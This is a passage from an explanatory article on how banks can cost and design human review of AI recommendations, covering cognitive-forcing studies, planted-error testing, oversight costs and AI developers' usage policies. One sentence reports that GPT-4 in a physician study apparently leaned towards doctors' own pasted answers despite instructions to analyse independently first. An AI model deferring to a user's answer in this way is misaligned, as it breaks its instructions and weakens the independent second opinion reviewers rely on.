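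Some harms have no obvious price. A customer who wrongly loses £50 may be unable to buy food that week. The bank doesn't have to put an exact value on this, because it only needs to decide whether the mistake would be worse than losing £333, the point at which a quick check pays for itself. It may well be worse if the customer has told the bank she is in financial difficulty.

Finally, laws such as the GDPR sometimes require a bank to review a decision even when the review costs more than it saves. Pan notes in The Business Times that a human checkpoint may also be needed for audit or accountability, even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. The rule is still useful for deciding how much checking to do beyond the legal minimum.

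### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Each percentage point added to the quick check's detection rate is worth £1 on each £5,000 dispute, so improving the check may be cheaper than replacing it. The best-known way to improve it is cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before accepting the AI's answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions of this on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions and picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to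 replace.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing raised the detection rate from 36% to 52%, although many people who rejected the AI's choice then picked another wrong ingredient. The three versions of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a simple delay.

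Forcing barely changed overall accuracy, and the averages imply that people who faced it did about five points worse on meals where the AI was right. That may be acceptable if missing an error is much worse than rejecting good advice, but a bank should expect some of both.

Users disliked forcing less than its reputation suggests. They rated it as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their trust in the AI and willingness to use the system were only slightly lower, and those differences could be due to chance. More worryingly, people who liked and trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A bank that lets staff choose the design they prefer may therefore end up with the one that catches the fewest errors.

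Buçinca and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from cognitive forcing than people who enjoy it less, when answers counted as correct only if they got both the ingredient and its replacement right. The two groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient alone.

Tests with language models are less encouraging. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), about 400 American crowdworkers answered questions from a law-school admission test and some estimation problems, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that half was wrong. On the law-school questions, participants kept their own answer only 44% of the time when bad advice contradicted it. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helped, but over-reliance was clearly still common.

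The researchers also tested three additions to the advice on those questions.

| Version of the advice | Kept own answer when the advice was bad | Followed the advice when it was good |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 44% | 66% |
| Disclaimer asking people to verify it | 56% | 71% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 52% |
| Final answer left out | 63% | 58% |

The disclaimer gave the best balance, but it did not have the same benefit on the estimation problems. The researchers also suspect that people would learn to ignore it. None of the additions significantly improved accuracy on either type of question.

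The falls in the last column could be due to chance, but they would be a serious problem if real. Suppose a bank's AI is right 98% of the time and highlighting had the same effect on its reviewers. Per 100 recommendations, they would catch about 0.4 more errors and reject about 14 more correct answers. Reviewers used to good advice would probably reject less of it, but a method whose gains and losses look balanced when half the advice is wrong can be a poor choice when errors are rare.

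*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared answering before and after seeing an LLM's opinion. The study gave 70 American physicians difficult diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, compared with 82% for those who answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by about nine points. Among those who followed the instructions, answering first took 92 seconds longer per case.

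This leaves open whether answering first prevents over-reliance. GPT-4 did well on these cases by itself, so following it usually helped, and Everett and colleagues did not report separately how often doctors caught its mistakes. In the transcripts, the AI also seemed to lean towards doctors' own answers when they pasted them in with the case, although its instructions told it to analyse the case independently first. A bank that wants two independent opinions should therefore get the AI's answer before showing it the analyst's.

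Another approach is to ask reviewers questions about the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written, some with planted errors. The group that had to identify the assumptions behind each plan accepted fewer faulty drafts than the group that answered "what if" questions, but not significantly fewer than the group that answered no questions.

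In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of an accurate review were less than half as high for people who identified assumptions as for people who answered no questions. This analysis also reverses the order of the tasks by difficulty, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards, in which case the questions about assumptions helped. Until Ghosh and colleagues clear this up, the study is weak evidence either way.

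Forcing has also failed in a setting with serious consequences. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. It also cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. This finding strengthens the case for page references.

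On this evidence, a bank should not count on any particular improvement from having reviewers decide first, but it may still be worth trying. At £40 an hour, an extra 92 seconds of review costs about £1. For a £5,000 dispute, the extra time pays for itself if it raises the detection rate by more than one percentage point, whereas for a £50 dispute a one-point increase is worth only a penny.

### Planted errors and accountability

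A bank can test whether a change like this works by planting errors. Airports use a version of this called threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and then tells the screener whether she caught them. A bank could do the same with the £5,000 disputes, as long as software removed the planted cases before anyone paid or refused a refund.

A rough estimate would be enough for the bank. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%, safely above the 34% at which the quick check stops being the best choice. At £4 per check, the test would cost £400 in reviewers' time, and the bank would also need to write convincing errors.

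Planting all the test errors in a single month could give misleading results, because people catch common errors more often than rare ones. The 990 disputes of £5,000 contain about 20 real errors a month, so planting 100 more would make errors six times as common. Planting 20 a month for five months would only double the monthly number. The planted errors also have to resemble the AI's real ones. If they are mostly typing mistakes, reviewers may catch nearly all of them and still miss a plausible misreading of the refund policy.

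Holding reviewers accountable for planted errors may raise their detection rate as well as measure it. In another of Skitka's simulator experiments, students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. The effect probably depends on what people are accountable for. Reviewers have more reason to check carefully if they must explain why they missed a planted error than if they only have to show that they signed every file, which encourages them to sign quickly. Reviewers who are blamed only for missed errors will probably become too cautious, because they can protect themselves by rejecting more correct recommendations, so the bank should count those wrong rejections too.

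### What oversight costs

There is little public evidence on the cost of human review. Pan's figure for oversight, 70% to 75% of an agent's variable running costs, comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*. Tokens, the units of text that AI suppliers charge for, account for another 20% to 25%. These percentages exclude fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey does not state how many banks it studied or how it measured the costs, so the oversight figure is best treated as an illustration.

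Other numbers in the article give a very rough estimate of what one review costs. In one example, signing up 2,500 new customers a year with an AI agent costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number raises the cost to $15,000 to $20,000. The extra customers therefore cost about $2 each. If oversight makes up 70% to 75% of that, and experts review 10% to 20% of cases, the share McKinsey expects for customer sign-ups, each review costs between $7 and $15. That is much closer to the quick check in the refund example than to the thorough one. But the estimate combines figures for different agents, so a bank should time its own reviewers.

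Human review can make up most of a bank's cost per case without being excessive. If the AI costs £1 per case and the reviewer costs £3, review makes up 75% of the total, but it is good value whenever it prevents more than £3 of losses per case. Its share also rises when tokens become cheaper, even if reviewers do the same work.

McKinsey recommends redesigning work so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler. Whether that saves money depends on how many errors reviewers still catch. If a simpler check of a £5,000 dispute costs £2 instead of £4 but catches 50% of errors instead of 60%, the bank saves £2 on the check but loses an extra £10 on average from missed errors.

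### What AI developers require

Some AI developers' usage policies require human review regardless of a bank's own calculation. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, prohibit automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The sensitive areas include credit, insurance and financial activities. An action is high-stakes if it materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or other consequential interests.

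This is a simple materiality test with no set amount. A £500,000 dispute would presumably qualify if it concerned a person's money, and most £50 disputes would not, but a bank has to decide where to draw the line. The policy also does not specify what a reviewer has to do, so a bank might argue that a six-second approval counts.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" certain AI recommendations about an individual before a firm acts on them. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendations, and the firm must tell the individual that it used AI. In finance, these requirements cover personalised investment and tax advice, insurance claims and pricing, and decisions to grant, refuse or change a loan. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* gives the policy's effective date as 12 November 2026.

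The requirement is the same for a £200 overdraft as for a £500,000 mortgage. With the numbers from the refund example, a quick check of a £200 overdraft costs £1.60 more than it saves, so a bank that made 20,000 such decisions a year would lose £32,000 by checking them all. In return, the customer gets a protection that does not depend on the bank's estimate of its own error rate. This matters because few banks have measured that rate and all of them save money by assuming it is low.

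Anthropic's rules are meant to protect individuals, so they are a poor guide to what matters most to a bank. They exclude business operations that don't involve a decision about a specific individual, which apparently leaves out the £4 million loan to the manufacturer. They also exclude internal drafting and summaries that are not the final recommendation, although these can still influence the decision.

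In a few cases, the policy waives review when the recommendation is wholly favourable to the individual. An insurer can let the AI pay a claim in full without human approval, but a lender cannot let it approve a loan without human approval. The distinction makes sense because a wrongly paid claim mainly costs the insurer, while a borrower can suffer from a loan she can't afford to repay.

Anthropic's earlier *Usage policy update* limited the company's requirements to output that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses. The current policy also covers recommendations that a firm uses to carry out a decision. A bank whose loan officers use Claude to decide on personal loans therefore seems to need a qualified reviewer, even if customers never see Claude's output.

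Other OpenAI documents have stricter rules. OpenAI's terms forbid using output about a person to make credit or insurance decisions about them, and they mention no exception for human review. *Using Operator in line with our policies* tells users of ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks online, not to automate stock trading or other investment transactions at all. A bank has to check which of these documents apply under its own contract before deciding how much review to do.
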